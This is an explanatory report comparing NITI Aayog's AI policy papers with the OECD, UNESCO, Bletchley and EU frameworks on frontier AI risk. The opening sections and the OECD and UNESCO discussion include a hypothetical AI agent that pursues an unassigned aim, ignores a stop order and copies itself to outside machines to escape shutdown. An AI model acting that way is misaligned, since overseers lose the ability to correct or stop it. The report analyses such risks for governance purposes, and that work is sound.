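# NITI Aayog's AI papers and frontier AI risk, compared with the OECD, UNESCO, Bletchley and EU frameworks

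## What NITI Aayog is and what counts as frontier AI risk

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the Indian government's policy think tank. It wrote the country's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018 and added papers on using AI responsibly in 2021 and 2022. Since then, a few companies have built general-purpose AI models that can find and exploit security flaws in software. The most capable of these models have raised fears that somebody will use one to do harm on a very large scale, or that people will lose the ability to control one. It is an open question whether NITI Aayog's papers address either risk, and how they compare on this point with texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the European Union, the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 and India's own IT ministry.

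### A think tank that cannot make rules

The Union Cabinet set up NITI Aayog on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. Its founding text, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Resolution* (2015), lists thirteen objectives, including working out national priorities with the states, designing long-term policy, giving advice, offering departments a forum to settle their differences, and monitoring programmes. None of the objectives lets it issue regulations, license products or fine companies. The think tank's own *Objectives and Features* similarly describes its job as providing "directional and policy inputs".

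A NITI Aayog paper on AI is not binding. A ministry may adopt it and a regulator may borrow from it, but a company can ignore it without penalty. The papers still carry prestige because the Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, chairs NITI Aayog and the chief ministers of all the states sit on its Governing Council. The vice chairman, Ashok Lahiri, and the chief executive, Anurag Jain, run it from day to day. Both are named in IANS's *PM Modi to meet new NITI Aayog leadership today, review policy priorities* (2026), a report of 5 November.

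NITI Aayog's mandate is also wide. The Cabinet wanted its advice on every key element of policy, and asked it to build national security into economic strategy on matters the government refers to it. Its lack of legal power explains why its AI papers impose no duties, but not why a given danger is missing from them, since it can warn of dangers without that power.

### How the lead on AI passed to the IT ministry

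NITI Aayog's AI work began with a sentence in a budget speech. In *Budget 2018-2019* (2018), delivered on 1 February, finance minister Arun Jaitley announced that NITI Aayog would start a national programme to direct India's efforts in AI, including research and applications. A week later, according to the tax and legal news site TaxTMI (2018), the Committee of Secretaries, which brings together the government's top civil servants, gave NITI Aayog the drafting work. But a separate government task force had just recommended an inter-ministerial mission to coordinate AI across India.

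The division of labour was unclear from the start. In the next paragraph of the Government of India's published text of the speech, Jaitley promised the Department of Science and Technology its own mission, which would include robotics and AI. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was soon preparing an AI programme as well.

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2018, is a discussion paper despite its title. In the introduction, Amitabh Kant, then chief executive, called it an "essential pre-read" and said it laid the groundwork for a strategy. He explained that he and his colleagues had deliberately left out costs and execution because these needed wider consultation.

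The rivalry peaked over funding. NITI Aayog asked for 7,000 crore rupees (70 billion) to carry out its plans, which included research centres and a shared cloud computing platform, while MeitY separately requested 400 crore. In late 2019 the government formed a committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to settle who should do what. Both bodies had seats on it, according to Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (2019). MeitY was chosen to run the programme and NITI Aayog to help with planning, officials said in Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*. One NITI Aayog official said the think tank runs only a few programmes anyway. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, dates the decision to September 2020.

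MeitY has since built on that position. On 7 March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, run by a division under MeitY. According to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), 4,563 crore of this goes to computing capacity and 20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the total, goes to "Safe & Trusted AI".

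In April 2026 the government also created an AI Governance and Economic Group, which Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* describes as the top inter-ministerial body on the subject. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chairs it. NITI Aayog's chief executive has one of the ten seats on the membership list reproduced in Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, calls MeitY the apex ministry for AI policy in its backgrounder *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), but still calls NITI Aayog the "anchor institution" for the national strategy.

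NITI Aayog's main AI papers are these:

- *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, June 2018
- *Principles for Responsible AI* (Part 1 of an "approach document"), February 2021
- *Operationalising Principles for Responsible AI* (Part 2), August 2021
- the Responsible AI paper on facial recognition, November 2022
- *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, October 2025

Only the strategy came out before MeitY took charge. Parts 1 and 2 came out five and eleven months afterwards, so they are advice from a body that no longer led on the subject.

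### Narrow AI, general AI and the frontier

The 2018 strategy defines narrow AI as AI that can do a single task or a set number of tasks, and general AI as AI that can do a wide range of tasks in a wide range of settings. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played noughts and crosses. The usual name for general AI today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most people who use the term add that the system should perform about as well as a person.

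Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lalitagauri Kulkarni, in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), applies the term to the latest versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Unlike AGI, which is a fixed threshold that a system either meets or does not, the term always applies to some models, and which ones changes as more capable models appear.

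The distinction matters for reading older documents. A paper that sets AGI aside as a distant prospect has not necessarily set aside frontier models, which may be dangerous even if they fall short of AGI. A paper that covers only narrow AI leaves out both AGI and frontier models, because a model that can both draft contracts and search for software flaws is not confined to a set number of tasks. A 2018 paper is unlikely to use the phrase "frontier AI", so the test is whether it considers such systems under any name.

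### Two frontier risks, and the harms that ethics papers treat

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its servers. The staff notice that it is pursuing an aim they never gave it, and they order it to stop. By then the agent has copied itself to machines the company does not own, where it continues to pursue that aim.

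Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Kulkarni points out that frontier models make it easier, faster and cheaper for attackers to discover and exploit vulnerabilities. A small group could, for instance, use one to find unknown flaws in India's instant payments network, telephone system and hospitals, and attack them all on the same morning. The model in this case does what its user wants, so the remedies differ from those for loss of control. Limiting access and monitoring users help against misuse, whereas loss of control calls for testing how the model itself behaves and having an effective way to stop it.

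Papers on AI ethics mostly treat other harms, above all bias, invasion of privacy and exclusion, of which India has many examples. Schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu have marked attendance by facial recognition, and the Observer Research Foundation objects that the technology puts children's privacy at risk and identifies them with limited accuracy. The Assam government credits an AI-based attendance app with removing 400,000 "ghost students" from the rolls, which has saved money on school meals, uniforms and textbooks. If such a system removed a real child by mistake, the child would lose these benefits, and this kind of exclusion does not require advanced AI.

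These harms differ from the frontier risks in kind as well as size. The school in such a case is a known organisation that can switch off its system and put the child back on the roll. Ethics principles are addressed to people who deploy AI in good faith, and they depend on someone being able to correct mistakes afterwards. A group planning a cyberattack will not follow them, and once a system has escaped its operators, there may be no chance to correct it.

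The ethics papers address harms that are happening now, to people with little means of complaint, while large-scale loss of control is still a forecast. A government with limited staff could reasonably start with the present harms. That is a reason to address them first, but not a reason to count a paper on bias as covering loss of control.

### Why the question is practical in 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, for defensive work. This is one model and one skill, but the cyberattack described above depends on that skill. Kulkarni is most troubled that a single provider holds such advanced cyber capabilities, and she asks whether access to them should be left to the market or overseen by government, with licences where necessary.

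Kulkarni recounts that in June the United States imposed export controls on two successor models and required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to them. Anthropic suspended all access, then restored it less than two weeks later for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions. An Indian bank that had hoped to check its own systems with the same tool still had no access at that point.

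Indian authorities have taken notice. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, has identified AI as a new form of operational risk in its *Financial Stability Report*. Banks use that category for failures of systems and processes, so this falls well short of a warning about catastrophe. A delay at MeitY is perhaps more telling. Vaishnaw announced on 8 October that a consultation paper would appear within a month, but it did not. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December, gives the ministry's explanation. Frontier models are now affecting the timetable of Indian policy, whatever the older papers contain.

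### Four questions for every text

The comparison rests on four questions:

1. Does the text cover advanced AI, meaning AGI or frontier models under any name?
2. Does it name loss of control, or describe it?
3. Does it name catastrophic misuse, or describe it?
4. Does it give anyone a duty to act on these risks?

The fourth is separate because a danger can appear in a list without anybody having to do anything about it.

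A "no" to any of the first three may mean that a paper never mentions the subject or that it expressly excludes it. Silence is weak evidence of what the writers thought, and it is weaker in earlier papers, because in 2018 few policy writers anywhere had frontier models in mind, whereas by 2025 the subject was hard to avoid. Express exclusion is more informative. If a paper says it deals only with narrow AI, its writers knew there was something beyond that and decided to leave it out.

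It is hard to tell whether a generally worded principle covers a frontier risk. A principle that AI systems must be safe and reliable could be read to cover loss of control, because a system that nobody can shut down is not safe. But it may have been written with a diagnostic tool that misreads X-rays in mind. One test is to ask what the developer of a frontier model would have to do differently because of the principle. If the answer is nothing in particular, the principle can be read to include the risk but does not address it. Legal force also matters, because a court can rule on how far a general word in a statute extends, but no one has the authority to do this for a discussion paper. A broad reading of a discussion paper therefore remains the reader's own suggestion.

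The EU AI Act is the only law among the texts compared. The Indian guidelines are the newest. MeitY launched them on 5 November 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

| Text | Author | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog's AI papers | NITI Aayog | 2018 to 2025 | None; advice to government |
| OECD AI Principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Not binding; a recommendation to governments |
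| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO's member states | November 2021 | Not binding; a recommendation to governments |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including India, and the EU | November 2023 | Not binding; a political statement |
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU | June 2024 | Binding law, with fines |
| India AI Governance Guidelines | MeitY | November 2025 | Voluntary |

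## What NITI Aayog's papers say about advanced AI

### The 2018 strategy

In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog proposed that Indian scientists work on general AI, but the ethics chapter does not discuss general AI. The strategy opens with a technical primer that distinguishes narrow from general AI, and weak AI, which only simulates thinking, from strong AI, which would think with a conscious mind. NITI Aayog reserves "superintelligence" for AI that is both general and strong and has overtaken human intelligence, "if it ever does". It notes that nobody had yet claimed to have built general AI and that most experts thought it was "a long way off".

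Tying superintelligence to consciousness was unhelpful, because an AI agent that has copied itself to other people's machines is equally hard to stop whether or not it is conscious.

NITI Aayog also included general AI in its research plans. It wanted the government to fund Centres of Research Excellence, academic institutes for fundamental research, at 50 to 100 crore rupees each. General AI was one of seven fields it listed as options for the centres, along with robotics, computer vision and AI that can explain its decisions.

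A more ambitious proposal was a "CERN for AI". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had suggested in 2017 that AI needed an international laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, which shares its results with the world. NITI Aayog wanted India to lead in creating one, with money from governments and large technology companies, and offered to coordinate the start. General AI is first on its list of suggested topics. NITI Aayog argued that no single country or company should keep the laboratory's results to itself. It mentions safety once in the proposal, when it credits OpenAI with having made a start because OpenAI's mission was to find a path to "safe artificial general intelligence". It does not explain there what might make general AI unsafe.

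The ethics chapter covers bias, the "black box" problem (nobody can say how a system reached its answer), privacy and security. Its security section discusses who should pay after an accident. NITI Aayog recommends that victims have to prove negligence, and that developers who took appropriate steps to design, test and monitor a product get some protection from liability. It also recommends that each company involved pay only for its own share of the damage, especially where somebody used the AI in an unexpected or prohibited way. Finally, it suggests that a lawsuit should require actual harm, not just fear of future damage.

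Allowing lawsuits only after actual harm is a sensible way to keep speculative suits from ruining start-ups that make ordinary products, but it works badly for frontier risks. A bank that learned that a new model could break into its payment system would have to wait for the attack before it could sue. NITI Aayog points to airlines, which became safe because investigators studied every crash and the industry changed its practice afterwards. That method works only when accidents are small enough for the industry to survive and learn from. The proposal covers only private lawsuits, however, and would not have stopped Parliament from requiring a licence for dangerous models.

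NITI Aayog also suggested an ethics council at each research centre, with common standards "on the lines of OpenAI charter". OpenAI had published its charter two months earlier, in April 2018, and the charter is mainly about AGI. In it, OpenAI worries that a late race to build AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, and promises to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close first and to help it instead. Councils that followed this charter would have had AGI safety on their agenda, and some would have been in centres researching general AI. But NITI Aayog did not say which part of the charter it meant, and its executive summary introduces the councils in terms of fairness, accountability and transparency, the usual themes of AI ethics.

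In an early critique, the Centre for Internet and Society's *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) welcomed the strategy but objected to its choice of sectors, which were health, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport. They were worried that defence was missing, because India was chairing the international group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons that year. Such weapons are a separate matter from frontier AI, since a drone that selects its own targets may have no other capabilities. But the criticism is relevant to misuse, because defence planners have to consider what an enemy would do with a technology, and none of the five chosen sectors requires this.

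### Part 1 and its limit to narrow AI

Part 1 of NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021) leaves out general AI. It takes its definition of AI from the 2018 strategy, and a box near the start restricts the discussion to narrow AI, meaning systems "designed to solve specific challenges" that would ordinarily require experts. The box also states that the wider ethical implications of AGI and "Artificial Super Intelligence" "are not considered in this paper". Amitabh Kant repeats the restriction in his introduction. Neither passage gives a reason. The exclusion was deliberate, and Tanay Mahindru, who contributed to Part 1, had also worked on the 2018 strategy, which included plans for general AI research.

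Part 1's limit to narrow AI excludes AGI and frontier models, but not everything built on frontier models. For example, a lender's loan-assessment tool built on a frontier model would be narrow AI and come under Part 1, but the underlying model would not.

NITI Aayog derives its principles from nine "considerations". Seven are system considerations, which concern people who deal directly with a particular AI system. Each comes with cases:

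| System consideration | A case in Part 1 |
|---|---|
| Understanding a system well enough to deploy it safely | An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background |
| Explaining individual decisions | IBM's Watson for Oncology, which doctors thought wrong whenever it disagreed with them |
| Consistent treatment of different groups | Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which rated men above women |
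| Wrongful exclusion from services | Fraud detection in public health insurance, where a warning may delay the hospital's payment but never the patient's treatment |
| Accountability | The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 |
| Privacy | Clearview AI, which trained facial recognition on over 3 billion images from social media |
| Security | Small changes to a picture that made a classifier take a panda for a gibbon |

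The Uber case comes closest to a loss of control. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. American investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NITI Aayog treats the case as a question of liability, asking whether the driver, the company or the technology should answer for the death. Loss of control over an advanced system would be a different failure, in which the operators are watching closely and still cannot stop it.

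"Security" in Part 1 means protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who corrupt the training data, alter an input or steal the model. NITI Aayog warns that such attacks could cause road accidents or make some systems "behave in an unintended manner". The security consideration does not cover attackers who use AI to break into other targets, such as a bank or a power grid.

The remaining two considerations, AI's effect on jobs and its malicious use, are societal. Under the heading "Malicious Use of AI", NITI Aayog describes the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 270,000 people agreed to take a personality survey through a Facebook app, which also collected information about their friends. In all, it gathered data on up to 87 million users, including 562,455 in India. Political campaigns then allegedly used the resulting psychological profiles to target their messages. Elsewhere, NITI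 Aayog mentions deepfakes and propaganda that stirs up social discord. These are grave matters for a democracy, but they are not catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon.

The seven principles that follow are safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. NITI Aayog grounds them in the Indian Constitution. Part 1 uses Article 21, which guarantees the right to life, mainly as the source of rights to healthcare and privacy, though it could also have used the article to address larger dangers.

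The safety principle is worded fairly broadly and could be read to cover loss of control. Under it, those who deploy AI should do so "reliably as intended", minimise the risks to all stakeholders and monitor the system throughout its life so that it performs "according to the desired goals". An agent that pursues an aim its operators never gave it fails that standard. But the principle would not oblige a frontier developer to test, before release, whether a model resists being shut down, or to keep a reliable means of stopping it. For unexpected harm it prescribes complaint procedures, care and compensation, which assume that somebody is still in charge and able to pay. Applying the principle to AGI would also contradict the box that rules AGI out.

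An appendix turns the principles into a checklist. Developers should form an ethics committee, ask it to estimate possible short- and long-term harm, and get its approval before deployment. A frontier company could use the same process to review dangerous capabilities, but the checklist does not include this use. It lists adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, only as a way to find bias. The accountability principle is narrower still, because it refers to assessments of the impact on "end-users", a term that does not cover the victims of a cyberattack made possible by a model.

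### Part 2 and the proposed council

In Part 2 of the *Approach Document for India*, which covers enforcement, Satish and Syal (2021) recommended regulating AI in proportion to risk, an approach they also found in the EU's April 2021 draft AI law. They wrote that the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices mandatory where a system could violate fundamental rights or is very likely to cause harm. Self-regulation could be enough for low-risk uses. Where the risks are not yet known, they recommended that regulators test the technology in a sandbox (a trial under relaxed rules) or a controlled deployment and monitor the results.

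Scaling the rules to the harm would suit frontier AI well, since a possible catastrophe would attract the strictest rules. But Satish and Syal hold that risk depends on the use and the setting. That is true of a tool that reads X-rays, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer does not know them all in advance. A regulator who looks at one use at a time will rate a letter-writing assistant as low-risk, although the model behind it may also be able to find security flaws. Controlled deployment is more promising. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

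In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring researchers to describe the wider impact of their work. Satish and Syal also proposed that the Indian government consider a similar requirement for all the AI research it funds, which would apply before a system has any use. It could have covered research on general AI, if anyone had pursued it at the centres planned in 2018.

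NITI Aayog also wanted a custodian for the seven principles, who would follow developments in AI, revise the principles and find ways to put them into practice. The emerging issues it named included the environmental impact of training models, trade and "the security implications of AI". It proposed a new advisory body for this work, the Council for Ethics and Technology. The council would be independent, cover the whole digital sector and help regulators identify high-risk uses. Its members would include computer scientists, lawyers, civil society groups, companies, and one expert each on national security and cybersecurity. These two experts would have been well placed to raise catastrophic misuse.

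The government's new AI Governance and Economic Group coordinates ministries from within, whereas Satish and Syal wanted a council that could advise them from outside.

Part 2 never mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. It also does not repeat Part 1's exclusion, so its council could in principle have taken up advanced AI without contradicting the paper. It keeps Part 1's list of considerations unchanged, and "malicious use" still means psychological profiling and false propaganda. The remedy it offers for this is research into ways to flag malicious content in local languages.

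### Facial recognition and the papers of 2025

The third paper in the series, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), applied the principles to facial recognition, with the airport scheme Digi Yatra as its case study. The 2024 version lists risks including inaccuracy, data breaches, opacity and loss of privacy. MediaNama reported a complaint by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that NITI Aayog had not addressed the dangers of police use.

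In autumn 2025, NITI Aayog's Frontier Tech Hub published several AI roadmaps. In these papers "frontier" refers to new technology in general, not specifically to advanced AI. The foreword to *AI for Viksit Bharat*, published in September, gives drug discovery and software-defined vehicles as examples of frontier innovation. The paper, named after the government's goal of a developed India, is about economic growth. NITI Aayog, working with the consultancy McKinsey, argues that AI could help raise annual growth from 5.7% to 8%, which would make the economy $1.7 trillion larger in 2035.

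The opening chapter lists governance among the conditions for this growth. NITI Aayog calls for "ethics guidelines and risk controls" in the same bullet point as cloud platforms and datasets. For the financial sector, it also suggests considering a new supervisory body that could build expertise in auditing AI models. In Gupta's *AI Adoption Can Bridge $1.4 Tn Growth Gap* (2025), a report for the news outlet ETV Bharat, outside experts warned that the same opportunity brings cyber risks and requires stronger safeguards.

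NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, published in October 2025, briefly mentions catastrophic risk. The introduction quotes Elon Musk's remark that AI "may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons" as an example of a "general dystopian view", but neither endorses nor disputes it there. The next quotation, from the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is about programming jobs, and the discussion remains on employment. NITI Aayog calculates that India's technology services workforce could shrink from at least 7.5 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031, or grow to 10 million if the country acts in time.

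The same month brought a roadmap on AI for inclusive development, which appears in NITI Aayog's *Division Reports*, its catalogue of publications.

### Answers to the four questions

The answers for the 2018 strategy are based on its primer, research proposals and ethics chapter, while those for Parts 1 and 2 are based on the complete texts.

| Text | Advanced AI | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | Duty to act |
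|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 strategy | Yes, as a definition and a research field | No | No | None |
| Part 1 | No, by express exclusion | No | No; "malicious use" means profiling and propaganda | None |
| Part 2 | No mention | No | No | None for these risks; it recommends mandatory practices for high-risk uses |

The two roadmaps on growth and jobs cover recent general-purpose AI, including chatbots and AI agents. Their opening chapters describe it as a source of productivity and a threat to employment, and impose no duties.

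### Defences of the omission

One defence is that India adopts AI but does not build frontier models. NITI Aayog said much the same in 2018, when it admitted that India was some distance from producing pioneering AI and recommended making the most of the "late-movers' advantage". On this view, the countries that train frontier models should worry about controlling them. The argument has some force for loss of control, which developers can do the most about, but it is weak for misuse because an attacker can use a foreign model against an Indian hospital.

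NITI Aayog sometimes saw India as a developer of advanced AI as well as an adopter. It wanted India to lead an international laboratory with general AI on its agenda, and the jobs roadmap urges the country to train scientists who will create the next large language models. Even a country that only adopts AI has some influence as a customer. Satish and Syal recommended that the government require responsible practices from all its AI suppliers, and such contracts could include conditions about dangerous capabilities.

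A second defence is that NITI Aayog only advises, and the IT ministry was taking over. The Observer Research Foundation's *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll* addressed its comments on NITI Aayog's two 2021 papers to the ministry, as the agency that would now have to act. This is a fair reason for NITI Aayog not to draft rules for frontier models, but not for leaving AGI out of a paper on ethics. NITI Aayog has also continued to publish about AI.

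The best defence of the exclusion is that it dates from February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with a wide range of uses, in 2020, but few officials anywhere had drawn conclusions from it. A government adviser at the time could reasonably put biased welfare systems ahead of superintelligence.

The stated scope of the 2021 principles holds up less well as a permanent limit, and NITI Aayog did not intend the principles to be permanent. In Part 1 it promised updates to reflect "the latest knowledge, innovation and technology advances", and in Part 2 Satish and Syal wanted a custodian to make those updates. The jobs roadmap shows why an update matters. It contrasts the AI that followed ChatGPT with "earlier generations of narrow AI". If that description is right, the scope of the seven principles excludes the systems that NITI Aayog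 now expects to transform Indian jobs.

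## The OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Bletchley Declaration

NITI Aayog published Parts 1 and 2 of its Responsible AI papers after the OECD Principles of May 2019 and before the UNESCO Recommendation of November 2021. Neither agreement originally mentioned AGI, loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Governments discussed these risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and India joined the resulting declaration.

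### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, gathered more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society to prepare it. Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. All but the first have fairly close counterparts among NITI Aayog's seven principles.

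The OECD addresses its principles to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life from design to retirement. This includes developers of frontier models, and the principles are not restricted to narrow AI. The OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out.

The OECD has since revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it changed the principles. These are the changes that bear on frontier risk:

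| Subject | 2019 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| What an AI system works towards | "Human-defined objectives" | "Explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Safety standard | No "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions | The same, with security risks added |
| Stopping a system | No specific provision; a general "capacity for human determination" | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks undue harm or shows undesired behaviour |
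| Misuse | A condition in which systems should remain safe | Also a reason for human oversight, whether or not the misuse is intentional |
| Examples of risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Harmful bias, human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights, intellectual property |

In 2019 the OECD's definition of an AI system reflected an assumption that people set the system's objectives, which poorly describes an AI agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it. The current definition allows for such agents and also covers systems that continue to adapt after deployment.

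The clause on overriding and decommissioning is the closest the current OECD text comes to addressing loss of control, though it describes only part of the problem and does not name it. Under the clause, a frontier developer would have to keep a working means of stopping its model, which NITI Aayog's safety principle does not require. But the clause assumes that the mechanism still works when somebody needs it, and a company cannot decommission an agent that has already escaped. The words "as appropriate" also leave open which systems need such a mechanism, and the clause does not specify who must provide it.

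The OECD's treatment of misuse is broad and rather vague. NITI Aayog's "malicious use" means profiling and propaganda, whereas the OECD's "intentional misuse" could be of any kind, including a cyberattack. Yet the OECD's examples of risks, which range from bias to intellectual property, do not include mass harm. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the 2024 revision as a way of addressing "general-purpose and generative AI". The principles do cover such models but contain no additional provisions for the most capable ones.

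India is not an OECD member and committed to the principles through other groups. In June 2019, trade and digital economy ministers from all G20 members, including India, met in Tsukuba, Japan. In their statement (G20, 2019), they committed to a human-centred approach to AI guided by the "G20 AI Principles", which they drew from the OECD's text and described as non-binding. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's recommendations on national policy. India thus accepted the 2019 wording, which had no clause on overriding a system.

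India moved closer to the revised text through the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments to which it belongs. GPAI ministers met in New Delhi in July 2024, two months after the OECD's revision, and reaffirmed their "collective commitment" to the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations in the GPAI (2024) declaration. They did not specify a version, but the revised OECD text was in force by then. They also announced a partnership with the OECD in which every member has an equal say, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. The ministers acknowledged risks from "advanced AI systems" in particular, including threats to safety and security and "potential malicious uses". This goes further than any of NITI Aayog's principles, but the declaration contains nothing about losing control of a system or about catastrophe.

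### The UNESCO Recommendation

India is a member of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021, three months after Part 2 came out. The Recommendation is far longer than the OECD's, with 141 paragraphs and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture and the environment. States apply it voluntarily.

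UNESCO did not adopt a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. Its Recommendation covers systems that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", which includes frontier models and would include AGI. NITI Aayog had excluded AGI from Part 1 nine months earlier.

UNESCO has a separate principle on human oversight, under which states should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity is always responsible for what an AI system does. It also opposes giving AI systems legal personality. People may choose to rely on a system because it works well, and may cede control to it "in limited contexts", but they remain responsible for the outcome. As a rule, they should not cede life-and-death decisions, and a human should have the final say on any decision that may involve life and death or have effects that are hard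 to reverse. If a hospital used AI to rank patients for its last intensive care bed, a doctor would still have to decide who gets it.

These provisions are rules about which decisions people should keep and who is responsible for the ones they delegate. They could be stretched to cover loss of control, since few things are harder to reverse than the escape of an AI agent, but an escaped agent takes control that nobody gave it. The company would still be responsible under UNESCO's principle, but that would not stop the agent.

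Under the proportionality principle, anyone who chooses to use AI has to justify both the choice and the method. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis. Where harm is possible, UNESCO calls for a risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm. In two of the firmest lines in the document, UNESCO also says that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or personal traits). Governments can commit both abuses with quite ordinary AI. A rule against mass surveillance would matter most in police use of facial recognition, which NITI Aayog's paper of the following year was criticised for leaving out.

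The Recommendation never mentions AGI, superintelligence or catastrophic risk. The word "existential" occurs once, in a passage about humanity's dependence on the environment. UNESCO's most speculative concern is that AI could "in the long term" challenge people's "special sense of experience and agency", which concerns dignity rather than survival. UNESCO may have left out catastrophic risk partly because the Recommendation addresses AI ethics only within UNESCO's mandate, and biological weapons and attacks on power grids are mainly the responsibility of other bodies.

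Even so, a government that wanted to act on frontier risk would find more to use in the UNESCO Recommendation than in Part 1. UNESCO asks states to work with researchers to "investigate, prevent and mitigate any potentially malicious uses", and does not limit these to propaganda. It also calls for international standards with measurable, testable levels of safety, continuing research into safety and security risks, and broad testing by developers before they release systems that may threaten human rights. A laboratory that checked whether a model could help make a pathogen would be doing much of this. But UNESCO does not ask for that check, and a developer could follow the Recommendation closely without considering it.

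In the Recommendation, UNESCO promised a method for assessing how ready each country is to apply it. UNESCO and MeitY jointly launched the report on India on 16 February 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). Ikigai Law, a law firm, was the implementing partner. The assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 stakeholders, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). TelecomLive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness* summarises the findings as strong talent and policy momentum, but gaps in inclusion, sustainability and the alignment of governance. Those consulted supported the government's principle-based approach, but wanted a clearer review of gaps in regulation and better coordination between the central government and the states. These are the Recommendation's own priorities, and assessing a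 country against them gives little reason to look for frontier risk.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

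Part 1 excludes general-purpose frontier models, but because of this addition, the declaration also covers some narrow systems that Part 1 includes. For example, a model that only designs proteins is narrow AI, so NITI Aayog's principles apply to it. If it could help somebody design a new toxin, it might well be frontier AI in the Bletchley sense too. NITI Aayog drew its line by how many tasks a system can do, while the governments at Bletchley were concerned with how capable and dangerous it is.

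The Bletchley Declaration says the most significant capabilities of these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Deliberate harm is misuse, and the governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They described the unintentional kind as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment is the match between what a system does and what people want from it. "Issues of control" is vague and could refer to a chatbot that ignores an instruction or to an agent that nobody can shut down. But the same paragraph warns of unintentional catastrophe, so it would be unreasonable to read the phrase as covering only the chatbot.

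The governments also said they were concerned because nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. This makes it harder to rate risk by use and setting, as Part 2 recommends.

The declaration is much weaker on duties. It assigns developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. It "encourages" them to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. By contrast, NITI Aayog's safety principle mainly concerns those who deploy a system, who may be unable to examine the underlying model.

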